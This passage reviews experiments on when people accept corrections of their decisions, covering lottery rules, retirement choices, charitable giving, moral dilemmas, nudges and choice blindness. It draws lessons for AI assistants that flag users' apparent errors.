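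Bayle and colleagues then recruited 451 people in the United States for a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives alone. The average reconciliation rate was again higher for the rule (21 percent) than for its reversal (7 percent), but the original laboratory rates were about 71 and 17 percent. The control-subtracted rate fell from 54 points to 14. Online participants may pay less attention, and 51 percent of the new sample accepted the reversed rule, which suggests that many did not understand what it would do. But inattention may not explain the whole drop. When Nielsen and Rehbeck moved their test of independence online, the share of violations that people corrected fell only from 34 to 31 percent.

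Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for why four of the rules had no clear effect. One is that people reject some of them, especially independence, as Slovic and Tversky's experiment and its later repetition suggested. The other is that dominance, independence and branch independence are harder to understand, because Nielsen and Rehbeck explained them with mixtures of lotteries, so people may not recognise a violation even when they see it on the screen. The first explanation fits the laboratory figures for independence poorly, since participants changed their choices to fit the rule about twice as often as they dropped it. The second does not explain the result for consistency, which is the simplest rule. The problem with consistency may be that only 5 percent of participants accepted the reversed rule, which leaves almost nothing to compare with.

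### A reason to take the worse lottery

Herweg and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favoured the rules, because almost any rule looks good next to a nonsensical reversal and the screens showed people no reason to break a rule. Like Humphrey and Kruse, they also objected that the revision stage left out everyone who had declined a rule.

Their own experiment, at the University of Bonn, used dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a rule they too call consistency. Their version is stricter, because it requires people to treat two lotteries alike whenever they offer the same chances of the same prizes. They left out the reversed rules and called the real ones "choice assistants" instead of "decision rules". In the revision stage, they reopened every choice that a rule covered, including choices that already fitted it, and showed those choices together.

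They also picked lotteries for which a thoughtful person might want to break the rule. In the following example, the columns are four possible results of a single random draw.

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20 percent chance of €30. Lottery 1 also offers a 42 percent chance of €9, while Lottery 2 offers only a 38 percent chance of €9. Lottery 1 therefore dominates and pays €0.36 more on average.

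But the lotteries differ in how disappointed a person could be once she knows the draw. If she takes Lottery 1 and the last column comes up, she gets nothing and sees that she could have had €30. Her worst disappointment with Lottery 2 is smaller, because in the second column she gets €9 and misses €21.

Whether regret justifies choosing Lottery 2 depends on how it grows with the money missed. If regret equals the money missed, her expected regret is 0.18 × 9 + 0.20 × 30 = 7.62 for Lottery 1 and 0.20 × 21 + 0.42 × 9 = 7.98 for Lottery 2, so she should still take Lottery 1. If large misses hurt disproportionately, the answer can change. For example, if regret grows with the square of the money missed, expected regret is about 195 for Lottery 1 and 122 for Lottery 2, and a person who cares enough about regret will knowingly take the dominated lottery. In an earlier experiment by Graham Loomes,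 Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, with prizes a third as large in pounds, 42 percent of 90 people took the dominated lottery.

Participants accepted the real rules less often when no reversed rules appeared beside them. They accepted them 61 percent of the time on average, ranging from 83 percent for dominance to 40 percent for branch independence. As in the American experiment, accepting a rule did not make people less likely to break it.

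Herweg and colleagues classified how each of 237 participants behaved on each of four rules, which gave 948 cases. In 59 percent of cases the participant never broke the rule, and in 16 percent the behaviour was too mixed to interpret. The other 25 percent were clear-cut violations. About 70 percent of these were intentional and 30 percent were mistakes. Dominance was the only rule for which mistakes were about as common as intentional violations.

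They also sorted participants into three groups, though most people's behaviour did not fit any of them. Among participants whose behaviour did fit, 24 percent never broke a rule, 24 percent broke rules only by mistake, and 52 percent intentionally rejected at least one rule. That last group was about 23 percent of all participants.

When a participant breaks a rule and then changes nothing in the revision stage, the classification counts the violation as intentional if she declined the rule at the start and as unclear if she accepted it, but never as a mistake. People kept their original verdict on a rule about 90 percent of the time, so some of the violations counted as intentional may come from people who just wanted to finish.

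Herweg and colleagues point out that in 29 percent of intentional violations, the participant had accepted the rule and then dropped it. That is good evidence of intention. In the other 71 percent, the main evidence is that she had declined the rule and kept her choices. But Nielsen and Rehbeck note that someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway gains little by accepting it.

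### Reconsidering retirement plans

Researchers can also show people a conflict without presenting any rule. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical retirement investments. The payoffs were the amounts they could spend each year from age 65.

One pair of questions described the same two plans, one risky and one safer, in two ways. In the two-step version, the saver's investments had an even chance of doing well or badly. If they did well, the risky plan gave her an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000 a year, and if they did badly, an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000. The safer plan was the same except that it paid a certain $150,000 if the investments did well. The one-step version gave only the overall chances, which for the risky plan were 25 percent for $225,000, 50 percent for $108,000 and 25 percent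 for $52,000. About 26 percent of the students chose different plans in the two versions.

Benjamin and colleagues call these first answers untutored choices. They then showed students two conflicting choices side by side and asked whether the situations were different enough for different choices to make sense. Students could change either choice, both or neither, and their final answers are their reconsidered choices. As a placebo, the researchers asked the same question about some pairs of choices that were already consistent.

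The results come from 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later. They revised 46.0 percent of the conflicting pairs into agreement but changed only 1.9 percent of the pairs that already agreed, a difference of about 44 percentage points. The pairs that already agreed serve as a placebo, but they are a weaker control than a reversed rule because they detect aimless changes but not a wish to satisfy an experimenter who has just pointed out a conflict.

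Over the two sessions, inconsistencies fell from 22.4 to 8.4 percent of those possible. Circular preferences, which violate transitivity, fell from 38.1 to 5.3 percent. Before choosing, more than half the students said they could imagine preferring one game-show prize to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. When they saw such circles in their own choices, they removed them 73 percent of the time by ranking the options.

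One kind of inconsistency did not decline, in which students chose differently at a later stage depending on whether they had first turned down a safe investment. The rate was 13.9 percent at the start and 14.2 percent at the end. If students had merely been trying to look consistent, this rate should have fallen with the others. A saver may care about having given up a guaranteed income, but Benjamin and colleagues tested one theory of this kind and it did not fit the data.

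People can become more consistent without discovering what they want. If the students were discovering what they wanted, their final choices should have matched across the two sessions more often than their first choices did. 68.1 percent of first choices matched, compared with 72.2 percent of final choices. This supports the idea that students were approaching a settled view, but the increase is small compared with the fall in inconsistencies.

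The wording may also have pushed students to make their answers consistent. The screen told them that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another, and the options kept the same letters in both questions. Benjamin and colleagues recommend replacing "but" with "and" and trying different labels.

### A second look without a lesson

The gentlest method is to show people their earlier choices and let them change them, without giving them a rule or an argument or mentioning a conflict. In *Risky Mistakes and Revisions*, Breig and Feldman (2020) studied whether choices that look random are partly mistakes, and when people correct them. As Benjamin and colleagues describe the experiment, participants faced 25 risky choices twice and could then revise some of them. Their average score on an index where 1 means full consistency with expected utility theory rose from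 0.676 to 0.761, about a quarter of the possible improvement. The index probably understates the effect, since participants could not revise every choice.

Chi Wai Yu, Jane Zhang and Sharon Zuo used a similar method in 2021 for lists of choices between a fixed option and an alternative that gradually improves. Anyone who switches to the alternative should stay with it as it improves, but some people switch back. The researchers let participants revise their answers to remove these reversals. Most of the transitivity violations that Nielsen and Rehbeck found were of this type, and their participants corrected 22 of 32.

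Crosetto and Gaudeul (2023) studied the attraction effect (also called the decoy effect). People often quickly picked the option that the decoy made look better, then revised their choice. As they did so, the effect fell to zero in one experiment and to about a third of its peak in another. It remained large when the two main options were equally good, so following the decoy left people no worse off.

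Participants in these experiments did not have to accept a rule first, so they cannot have changed their choices to honour an earlier commitment. People correct violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives both when they see the rule and when they simply have more time, which makes the case for this rule stronger than for any other here. If an assistant suspects that a decoy option influenced a user's choice, it may only need to show her the choice again before she pays.

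### What raises and lowers the rate

The three larger experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues | Benjamin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people see | A rule they accepted and the choices that broke it | A rule, their verdict on it and all related choices | Two of their choices, with no rule |
| Control | Reversed rules | None for the rules; choices that fit are also open | Pairs that already agree |
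| Choices open to revision | Only violations of accepted rules | All choices a rule covers | Conflicts and a quarter of the agreeing pairs |
| Order of revision | One violation at a time | All choices under a rule together | One pair at a time, then circular choices |
| Stakes | Real, up to $30 | Real, up to €60 | Hypothetical retirement income |
| Main result | 47% of violations changed to fit the rule | 30% of clear-cut violations were mistakes | 46% of conflicts revised into agreement |

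The results depend heavily on who is counted. When Herweg and colleagues excluded everyone who had declined a rule at the start, the share of clear-cut violations that were intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule. It fell from 45 to 13 percent for dominance and from 91 to 63 percent for branch independence.

The same exclusion matters less in Nielsen and Rehbeck's data, because few people declined the rules. Bayle and colleagues' counts imply about 69 violations of declined rules, compared with 468 violations of accepted ones. If all 69 were intentional, along with the 59 cases in which people dropped a rule, intentional violations would make up about 37 percent of the clear-cut cases, still far below the 70 percent in Bonn. Much of the remaining gap is probably because the rules were less popular in Bonn.

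Nobody has isolated the cause of that lower popularity. Leaving out the reversed rules may have removed a flattering comparison, as Herweg and colleagues intended. But they also changed the name, explained some rules more precisely and recruited in another country. Randomly assigning people to see the rules with or without their reversals would show whether the omission contributed.

Herweg and colleagues isolated the effect of the display. They showed another 112 people the same lotteries as plain lists of prizes and chances, which hid what a person would miss out on after each draw. None of them chose a dominated lottery. For the other three rules, 71 to 87 percent of clear-cut violations were intentional, much as before. So the display determined whether people broke the dominance rule, but had little effect on how they judged violations of the others.

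Making a rule harder to reject hides disagreement. In another version of their experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck charged participants $1 to make a choice themselves instead of leaving it to the rule. The endorsement rate stayed at about 45 percent, but the share of violations in which people dropped the rule fell from 13 to 4 percent, and the share they left unresolved rose from 37 to 49 percent. An assistant that makes a rule tedious to switch off could also get fewer rejections and mistake that for acceptance.

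People sometimes change a choice to fit a rule without much reflection. In the online study of independence, those who changed their choice first clicked after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the rule. Participants with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices in 36 percent of violations and dropped the rule in 17 percent. For those with above-average scores, the rates were similar, at 27 and 30 percent. A quick answer can come from a strong preference, as Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, but it can also come from deference to the rule.

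A single endorsement rate is therefore a poor guide to whether an assistant may correct a given type of choice. An assistant that must rely on one should first subtract the control rate, because an inflated rate would lead it to correct people who never agreed.

### Conflicts that people leave standing

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, participants kept both the rule and the choices that broke it in over a third of violations. The share was similar for reversed rules, at 33 percent, so the rule's appeal seems to have little effect on how often people keep both.

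Tiredness is one likely reason participants left conflicts unresolved. They left 31 percent unresolved the first time they could revise choices under a rule and 40 percent the last time, though this difference could be chance. In the version with the $1 charge, where people had more conflicts to work through, the share rose from 33 to 65 percent. Many participants also saw little value in revising. Only 46 percent were willing to pay $1 for the chance to revise choices under at least one rule, though that was a high price, since the lotteries in a typical question differed in average value by less than $2.

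Others probably did not see what was wrong. In one of the dominance questions, participants chose between these lotteries:

- **Lottery A:** a 10 percent chance of $1.25, a 5 percent chance of $9 and an 85 percent chance of $9.75.
- **Lottery B:** a 5 percent chance of $1.25, a 5 percent chance of $1.50 and a 90 percent chance of $9.75.

Lottery B never pays less than lottery A, although A looks better on the middle line, where it offers $9 instead of $1.50. The instructions had told participants to imagine a roll from 1 to 100, with the lowest numbers paying the first prize on the list. On rolls from 6 to 10, B pays $1.50 and A pays $1.25. On rolls from 11 to 15, B pays $9.75 and A pays $9. On every other roll they pay the same, so even a person who hates regret has no reason to take A.

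Of the 59 people who had accepted the dominance rule and still chose A, only 20 corrected the choice after seeing the explanation. Another 27 left the conflict unresolved, and 11 dropped the rule. It is hard to believe that 38 people had a considered preference for A. Keeping a choice after an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the choice was intentional, and this also applies to the Bonn results.

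Some people have reasons to keep choices that seem inconsistent. Gilboa and two co-authors argue that a person can keep a general rule and still make an exception when it conflicts with a strong preference. Benjamin and colleagues asked students why they wanted different choices in two situations that the theory treats as the same. In 57 percent of cases, students answered that the situations were different enough to justify different choices, and in 25 percent, that some of the options were equally good to them. Few said they were confused or did not know what they preferred.

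If the conflict remains unresolved, the assistant may not correct anything, but it can ask the same follow-up question. Suppose the ticket holder still wants to ignore lost money in general and still wants the taxi. If she says that going and staying home are equally good to her, the assistant can treat either choice as fine. If she says that tonight is different because she bought the ticket to make herself go out more, the assistant can add that exception to the rule before the next concert.

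## Moral, charitable and everyday judgments

Few people choose between lotteries outside experiments, so an AI adviser would encounter most apparent errors in everyday judgments, such as how much to give to charity, whether someone acted wrongly or whether to follow a hunch. Researchers have tried to correct several such errors but have seldom asked people whether they agreed with the correction. Their results also show a gap in the test, because a person can agree that a judgment is an error and still not want it corrected.

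### One child or millions

Charities often show a photograph of one child because they believe people give more to a named victim than to many anonymous ones. Psychologists call this tendency the identifiable victim effect. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested how teaching people about the effect changes their giving. They paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 in one-dollar bills for an unrelated survey, then handed each person a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters showed Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave statistics about hunger in Africa, such as the more than three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi.

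Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people usually react more strongly to specific people with problems than to statistics. Its example was "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas and received more than $700,000 in donations.

| Average gift out of $5 | No lesson | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Letter about Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Letter with statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

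The lesson cut donations to Rokia by about half and hardly changed donations to the many victims, so people who had read it gave almost equally to the two appeals.

Two further experiments produced the same pattern without a lesson. Among 159 people, the average gift was $2.38 for Rokia's usual letter and $1.43 for a version that included the statistics. Another 165 people either did arithmetic or described their feelings before they read a letter. Those who had done arithmetic gave Rokia $1.19 on average, and those who had described their feelings gave her $2.34. People who read the statistics instead gave about $1.50 after either task. Small and colleagues conclude that deliberate thinking weakens sympathy for one person without creating sympathy for the many.

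Each person read one letter and gave once, so the experiments can't show how many people would have revised an earlier gift. Nobody asked the donors whether they agreed with the lesson or were happier with the smaller sum.

It is far from clear that they would have been. Small and colleagues point out that there is no correct amount to give, so nobody can call the gift to Rokia too large or the gift to the millions too small. The only apparent error is the inconsistency. A donor who learned that she would give $2.83 to one child and $1.17 to millions could remove the inconsistency by lowering the first gift or raising the second. She could also leave both gifts as they are if she thinks that a child whose name she knows has a special claim on her. If she wants her money to do as much good as possible, she would probably move some of it from Rokia to the others. Giving Rokia $1.47 less and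 keeping the money would make her consistent, but it would help neither Rokia nor the others.

An assistant that recited the lesson and recorded the smaller gift as her considered choice would therefore skip the important question. It could instead show her the two appeals side by side, as Benjamin and colleagues did with retirement plans, and let her set both amounts.

Her motive matters too. *Giving in to help an identified person* raises the question of whether people give more to an identified person because they care about that person or to avoid the guilt of refusing. A donor who cares about Rokia might resent an assistant that talked her out of the gift, while one who gave to avoid guilt might be relieved.

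Thinking can sometimes make people more generous. Small and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged which patients with AIDS deserved subsidised drugs. When a second task distracted them, liberals gave less help to patients they blamed for their illness than to other patients, but they helped both groups equally when they could give the decision their full attention. Small and colleagues also suggest that favouring named victims may be a tolerable flaw, since a charity that stopped using photographs of single children might raise less money overall.

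The researchers worried about a demand effect, because participants who read that people give "more" to named victims might have taken this to mean "too much". They gave the lesson to 99 more participants, half of whom read instead that people react less strongly to statistics. Average gifts ranged from $1.00 to $1.43 and did not differ reliably between the two wordings. The misreading is therefore an unlikely explanation, although both versions told participants that researchers had noticed an inconsistency in how people give.

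Later evidence has put the effect itself in doubt. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one replication attempt, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, and marks it as failed. In the original experiment with the lesson, the type of victim explained about 6 percent of the variation in gifts not explained by other factors, compared with practically none in the replication, where the upper limit was 0.3 percent.

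Gilad Feldman, a psychologist who worked on that replication, summarised the wider evidence in a signed peer review. A 2016 analysis of 41 results from 22 experiments found a weak correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and giving more. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same studies, found signs that unsuccessful experiments had gone unpublished, and estimated the correlation at 0.002.

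If people do not favour named victims, the lesson has nothing to correct and misinforms donors about how people behave. Horter and colleagues defended their bias detector by arguing that it corrects only biases that long-running experiments have established. But researchers had studied the identifiable victim effect for about two decades before this replication. An assistant should therefore check that the evidence for a bias still holds, and that the donor shows it, before flagging it.

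### Moral verdicts after reflection

Moral judgments can depend on things few people would defend, such as the order in which cases come up. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether expertise or careful thought removes this influence. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

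Each participant rated two actions on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. The cases resembled the train dilemma in the experiment with Pip. Everyone judged a person who flips a switch to divert a runaway boxcar away from five people and toward one. Some also judged a person who pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path, and the rest judged a person who pulls a lever to drop the victim through a trapdoor.

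Seeing the switch case second instead of first moved the average rating for flipping the switch from 3.2 (slightly good) to 4.2 (slightly bad). It also raised the share of people who gave flipping the switch the same rating as pushing the hiker from 24 to 45 percent.

Wording had an even larger influence. In one case, a disease was expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and would otherwise save nobody. Both would save 200 people on average. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32 percent of philosophers chose the gamble when the text described how many people would be saved, and 79 percent when it described how many would die. Among the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 percent.

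Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether reflection would reduce the influence of order and wording on people's judgments. They told a random half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent about twice as long on the boxcar cases, but order and wording influenced them just as much as the other half. The effects were no weaker among philosophers who already knew the problems, claimed expertise in them or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand.

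One can defend the influence of wording. The psychologist David Mandel argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the safe programme look better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people should then have followed the wording of the second case they saw as closely as that of the first. Instead, their second answers shifted towards their first. They add that experts should have been less likely to misread the numbers.

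Reflection did change some verdicts. Of the participants who had to reflect, 39 percent rated the two boxcar actions as equally bad, compared with 54 percent of the others. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* reports a similar tendency in three experiments, in which people who thought about their reasons became more sensitive to moral norms. Reflective Pip's questions, by contrast, led people to treat two trolley cases more alike. Reflection can evidently move a moral verdict in either direction, and order can still influence the verdict afterward.

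Schwitzgebel and Cushman assumed that philosophers would not, on reflection, endorse the influence of order or wording on their judgments. This is plausible, but nobody asked the participants. Even a philosopher who agreed that order was irrelevant would not know what to correct, because she might have no way to tell whether her true rating of the switch case was closer to 3.2 or 4.2. An assistant could reduce the problem by showing her both cases before asking for a verdict on either.

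Asking about a general principle has the same problem, because examples can influence that answer too. Among philosophers who had judged the trapdoor case, 32 percent said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way is morally better than doing so impersonally, compared with 22 percent of those who had judged the push. An assistant that asks for a person's principles in advance, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with rules of choice, may get a different answer depending on which examples the person has recently seen.

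### Reasons and changes of mind

Giving people reasons against their verdict is a more direct way to correct it than telling them to reflect. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) had people choose between two options in moral dilemmas. Participants then read reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both, and decided again.

People were more likely to keep their decision than to change it, whichever reasons they read. Opposing reasons changed more minds than supporting ones, but the difference was small, and the first decision predicted the final one far better than the reasons did. People also rated reasons for their own side more favourably. The researchers asked participants to evaluate the reasons, which is closer to asking for agreement than what was done in most of these studies. But someone who gives an opposing reason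 a low rating may have found a flaw in it or may just dislike its conclusion.

These moral verdicts seem firmer than the lottery choices in Humphrey and Kruse's experiment, where many participants switched after one argument. People probably have little attachment to a choice between two lotteries, but they may feel that their decision whether to sacrifice one life for five reflects what kind of person they are.

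*Just wrong?* found similar stability in research on moral dumbfounding, the tendency to stick to a moral verdict after running out of reasons for it. In one study, 181 people judged four scenarios and later gave revised judgments. The share who called an act wrong changed by less than 5 percentage points in every scenario. In another study, of 253 people, the share fell by 11 points in one scenario and by less than 5 in the others. These are net changes, so they could hide people who switched in opposite directions, as some did in Humphrey and Kruse's experiment.

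People's moral judgments change over time, but mostly for no reason they can report. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, participants rated the same scenarios on three occasions. Sixteen percent said they had changed their mind about at least one scenario after thinking about or discussing it, though some of them had not changed any rating. Those who reported a change of mind and did change a rating accounted for only about a sixth of all the shifts in ratings between occasions. If a user's moral opinion changes after a conversation, an AI assistant should not assume that its arguments caused the change.

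AI advice can still have a consistent effect. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants weighed civilian deaths against the total number of lives saved, received two rounds of advice from AI advisers and gave a final rating. For about two thirds, the final rating was the same as the first. Nineteen people, or 32 percent, moved toward protecting civilians more, and only one moved the other way. The shift is too one-sided to look random, though some of it may be deference to the advisers.

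### Knowing better and doing it anyway

The reflective endorsement test assumes that people who recognise an error will want to be rid of it. Many psychological theories similarly assume that people who detect a mistaken intuition through slower thinking will also correct it. Risen (2015), in *Believing What We Do Not Believe*, argues that detecting and correcting an error are separate steps. Superstitious people often know that their belief makes no sense but act on it anyway, which she calls acquiescence.

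Walco and Risen (2016), in *The Empirical Case for Acquiescing to Intuition*, tested this idea with small games. In one, people could win $3 by drawing a red marble from one of two trays. The first tray held 10 red marbles and 90 white ones, a 10 percent chance of winning. The second held 1 red and 8 white, an 11 percent chance. The first tray is tempting because it has more red marbles. Participants reported which tray felt more likely to give them a red marble, which they should choose on reason alone, and which they wanted.

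In another game, 150 people saw three envelopes, one of which contained $5. Some of them picked an envelope, wrote their name on it and then heard that they could swap it for both of the others, which would double their chance of winning from one third to two thirds. The comparison group chose between one envelope and the other two without picking one first. Among people who correctly said that two envelopes were more likely to win, those who had written their name on one were more likely than the comparison group to choose a single envelope. A similar difference in the marble game could have been due to chance, so Walco and Risen called that result only suggestive.

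A third game used blackjack, and a later study used American football. In the football scenario, a team had to either kick the ball away or try to gain the last few yards it needed. The statistics favoured trying. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intuition May Overpower Probability in Decision Making*, 81 of the 205 people who got this scenario felt that kicking was better but recognised that trying was the rational choice. Over half of the 81 chose to kick. They may have been only about a fifth of the 205, although the article's introduction gives the impression that over half of all participants knowingly followed a bad intuition. Across the four studies, between 30 percent and just over half of those with a faulty intuition followed it anyway.

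*Moderators of Acquiescing to Intuition* reports four more studies with the same basic result. How often people returned to their first answer depended partly on the task and on how reflective they were.

The questions in these games were only about the best way to win. Participants with envelopes said which option was "most likely" to win, and those with marbles said what they should choose if they wanted a red one. Nobody asked them whether winning was all they cared about, so their answers measured something narrower than agreement that a choice was a mistake.

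Someone holding an envelope might also care about regret. Suppose she wouldn't regret keeping a losing envelope but would hate to have given away the winner. Her envelope holds the $5 prize one time in three, so swapping gains her $1.67 on average. Keeping it makes sense if avoiding that regret is worth more than $5 to her, since swapping would cause the regret only one time in three. This would be a strong reaction to a $5 prize, but someone with more money at stake could reason the same way.

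Daniel Walco offers two other explanations. People may give in to their intuition when ignoring it seems worse than ignoring the statistics. They may also persuade themselves that a rule which holds in general doesn't apply this time. Participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment made similar exceptions to rules they had accepted, and some of the conflicts they left unresolved may have been acquiescence.

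### Admitting an error and wanting it corrected

Acquiescence splits the test into two questions, whether the person agrees that her judgment is an error and whether she wants it corrected. For example, a traveller might ask her assistant never to book her a seat in row 13, while admitting that the number makes no difference to her safety. If the assistant takes that admission as permission to book row 13 for the extra legroom, she will be uneasy for the whole flight and rightly annoyed.

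The two answers can combine in four ways.

| | Wants the correction | Does not want the correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Calls it an error** | The ticket holder says she was being silly and asks the assistant to cancel the taxi | The traveller knows row 13 is safe and still wants to avoid it |
| **Does not call it an error** | A customer sensibly stopped after comparing three phone contracts but would like a better one | The ticket holder bought the ticket to make herself go out and wants the taxi |

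The test currently uses only the first question, so it gives the wrong answer in two of these cases. It lets the assistant overrule the traveller, who has admitted an error but does not want help with it. It also forbids the assistant to switch the customer's contract, even if she would be delighted, because she made no mistake. An assistant that asks both questions can use the first answer to understand what went wrong and the second to decide whether it has permission to act.

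One objection is that a person's refusal to be corrected may come from the same impulse as the error. A gambler who knows the odds and wants to keep playing resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict if he also wishes the craving did not move him. His refusal at the roulette table is then poor evidence of what he wants on reflection. The traveller is different if she considers her superstition a harmless quirk and would still say so when calm. An assistant can tell the two cases apart by asking each person about correction well before the gambling or the flight.

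### Attitudes to being nudged

Surveys on nudges are the largest body of evidence on whether people approve of correction in general. *A World-Wide Consensus on Nudging?* (Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber, 2017) surveyed nationally representative samples in Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Japan, Russia, South Africa and South Korea, and found strong majority support in every country except Japan. *Trusting nudges*, by Reisch and colleagues, found majority support for all 15 nudges tested in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, South Korea and the United States in 2017 and 2018. People who trusted public institutions more also approved of nudges more.

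Whether people approve of a nudge depends on what it does. Research Live's *BE bites* reports that 80 percent of Americans in one survey approved of automatic enrolment in retirement savings plans, and 74 percent approved of compulsory graphic warnings on cigarette packets. But 73 percent disapproved of a default that would donate $50 of a person's tax refund to the Red Cross unless she opted out. Users would probably also object to an assistant that increased their charitable gifts by default because it judged that they give too little to anonymous victims.

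These surveys ask about policies for everyone, and a non-smoker can approve of cigarette warnings without accepting any correction of her own behaviour. They also ask about governments, and the link with trust suggests that people might judge the same reminder differently if it came from a company's AI system, whose motives they may doubt.

People may also overestimate how open they are to correction. UCLA Anderson Review's *Closely Held Political Beliefs Often Immune to Conflicting Information* describes research by Matthew Lilley and Brian Wheaton on American political beliefs. People said evidence would change their minds, but it mostly did not.

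Willingness to pay for a nudge is a more demanding measure than approval of it. Allcott and Kessler (2016), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, studied one-page letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and give energy-saving tips. About 10,000 gas customers in upstate New York were in the programme. After the first winter, the researchers offered them a series of choices between more letters and cheques of various sizes. The choices had real consequences, and people could also indicate that they would pay to avoid the letters.

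The average household would pay just under $3 for a second year of the letters, but 34 percent of households valued them at zero or less. Allcott and Kessler describe this group as preferring not to be nudged even for free, though some of them may have been indifferent.

They explain the value of a nudge to the person who receives it with the formula

Δ*V* = −Δ*e* · *p* + Δ*f* + Δ*M*.

Here *e* is the amount of energy used and *p* is its price, so the first term is the money a household saves when it uses less. The second term, Δ*f*, is the change in what the energy does for the household, such as the comfort it loses by turning down the heating. The last term, Δ*M*, is the pride or guilt the letter causes. In the experiment, people valued the letters at about 54 percent of the money they saved. By that ratio, a household that valued them at $3 saved roughly $5.50 on gas and lost the other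 $2.50 in money, time, comfort or peace of mind.

An evaluation that counts only the energy saved misses these costs. This standard approach overstated the programme's benefit to society by a factor of six in the 2016 version, and by a factor of 3.7 in a later version by Allcott and Kessler. Most of the debiasing experiments have the same weakness. A reminder that spares the ticket holder a miserable evening may also make her feel foolish, and her changed plan does not show which matters more to her.

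The price people put on the letters shows whether they want the correction, but not whether they think they were making a mistake. A family can use a lot of gas because they have a draughty house and a new baby, and still welcome the tips. Allcott and Kessler expect that if people had to sign up for the letters, inertia would keep most of those who want them from enrolling. They propose using data to predict which households would benefit and sending them the letters by default.

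An assistant can ask its user directly, since it is already talking to her. Allcott and Kessler put their question to people who had received the letters for a winter and knew what they were like. The assistant could likewise remind the ticket holder about sunk costs for a month, then ask whether she wants the reminders to continue.

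## How far a reflective verdict can be trusted

If an assistant asks the ticket holder whether she made a mistake and acts on her answer, it is treating that answer as a measurement, which can fail in several ways. She might answer differently next week, or her answer might not match the standards she usually lives by. The assistant might also have produced her answer by the way it led her reflection, in which case it would be measuring its own influence.

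### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested whether people notice when they receive the option they rejected. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and, for some pairs, asked them to explain their choice. In 3 of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

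Participants noticed only 13 percent of the 354 swaps at once. Counting people who said afterwards that they had suspected something raised the total to at most 26 percent. Unlimited time to choose helped a little, but swaps between very different faces were no easier to notice. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real ones. Some explanations must have been invented, because they mentioned features that only the substituted face had. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar immediate detection rate of 16.9 percent, though three quarters of its participants eventually detected at least one swap.

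People may not care much which of two strangers they called attractive, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some statements were general principles and others were about current political issues, such as whether the state should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. A lightly glued slip of paper on the first page then came off and exposed reversed versions of some statements, with "forbidden" changed to "permitted", for example, but left the ratings unchanged. The experimenter asked participants to read aloud and explain three answers, two of which now meant the opposite of what they had meant before.

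Participants corrected about 47 percent of the reversed answers, usually by saying that they must have misread the question. But 69 percent accepted at least one reversal, and 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with more extreme ratings noticed reversals more often, but 31 percent of reversals still went unnoticed when the original rating was a 1 or a 9. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no more likely than the rest to notice.

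Before each explanation, the experimenter summed up the participant's answer in a question that began "so you do agree that" or "so you don't agree that". AI assistants also routinely sum up what users have said. An assistant with a faulty memory could tell the ticket holder, "You said last month that you wanted me to stop you on evenings like this", when she had only said she was trying to spend less. If she resembles Hall and colleagues' participants, she may accept the summary and give a good reason for it. An assistant that relies on advance consent should therefore show her exactly what she wrote.

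### Noticing without saying so

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, argue that many people in these experiments notice the swap but keep quiet. They had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, which later showed the wrong picture in 8 of 30 rounds. Participants reported 56 percent of the swaps at once, and 92 percent in total when those they picked out from memory afterwards are included. They wrongly picked out only about 3 percent of the other pictures, so they were not just guessing.

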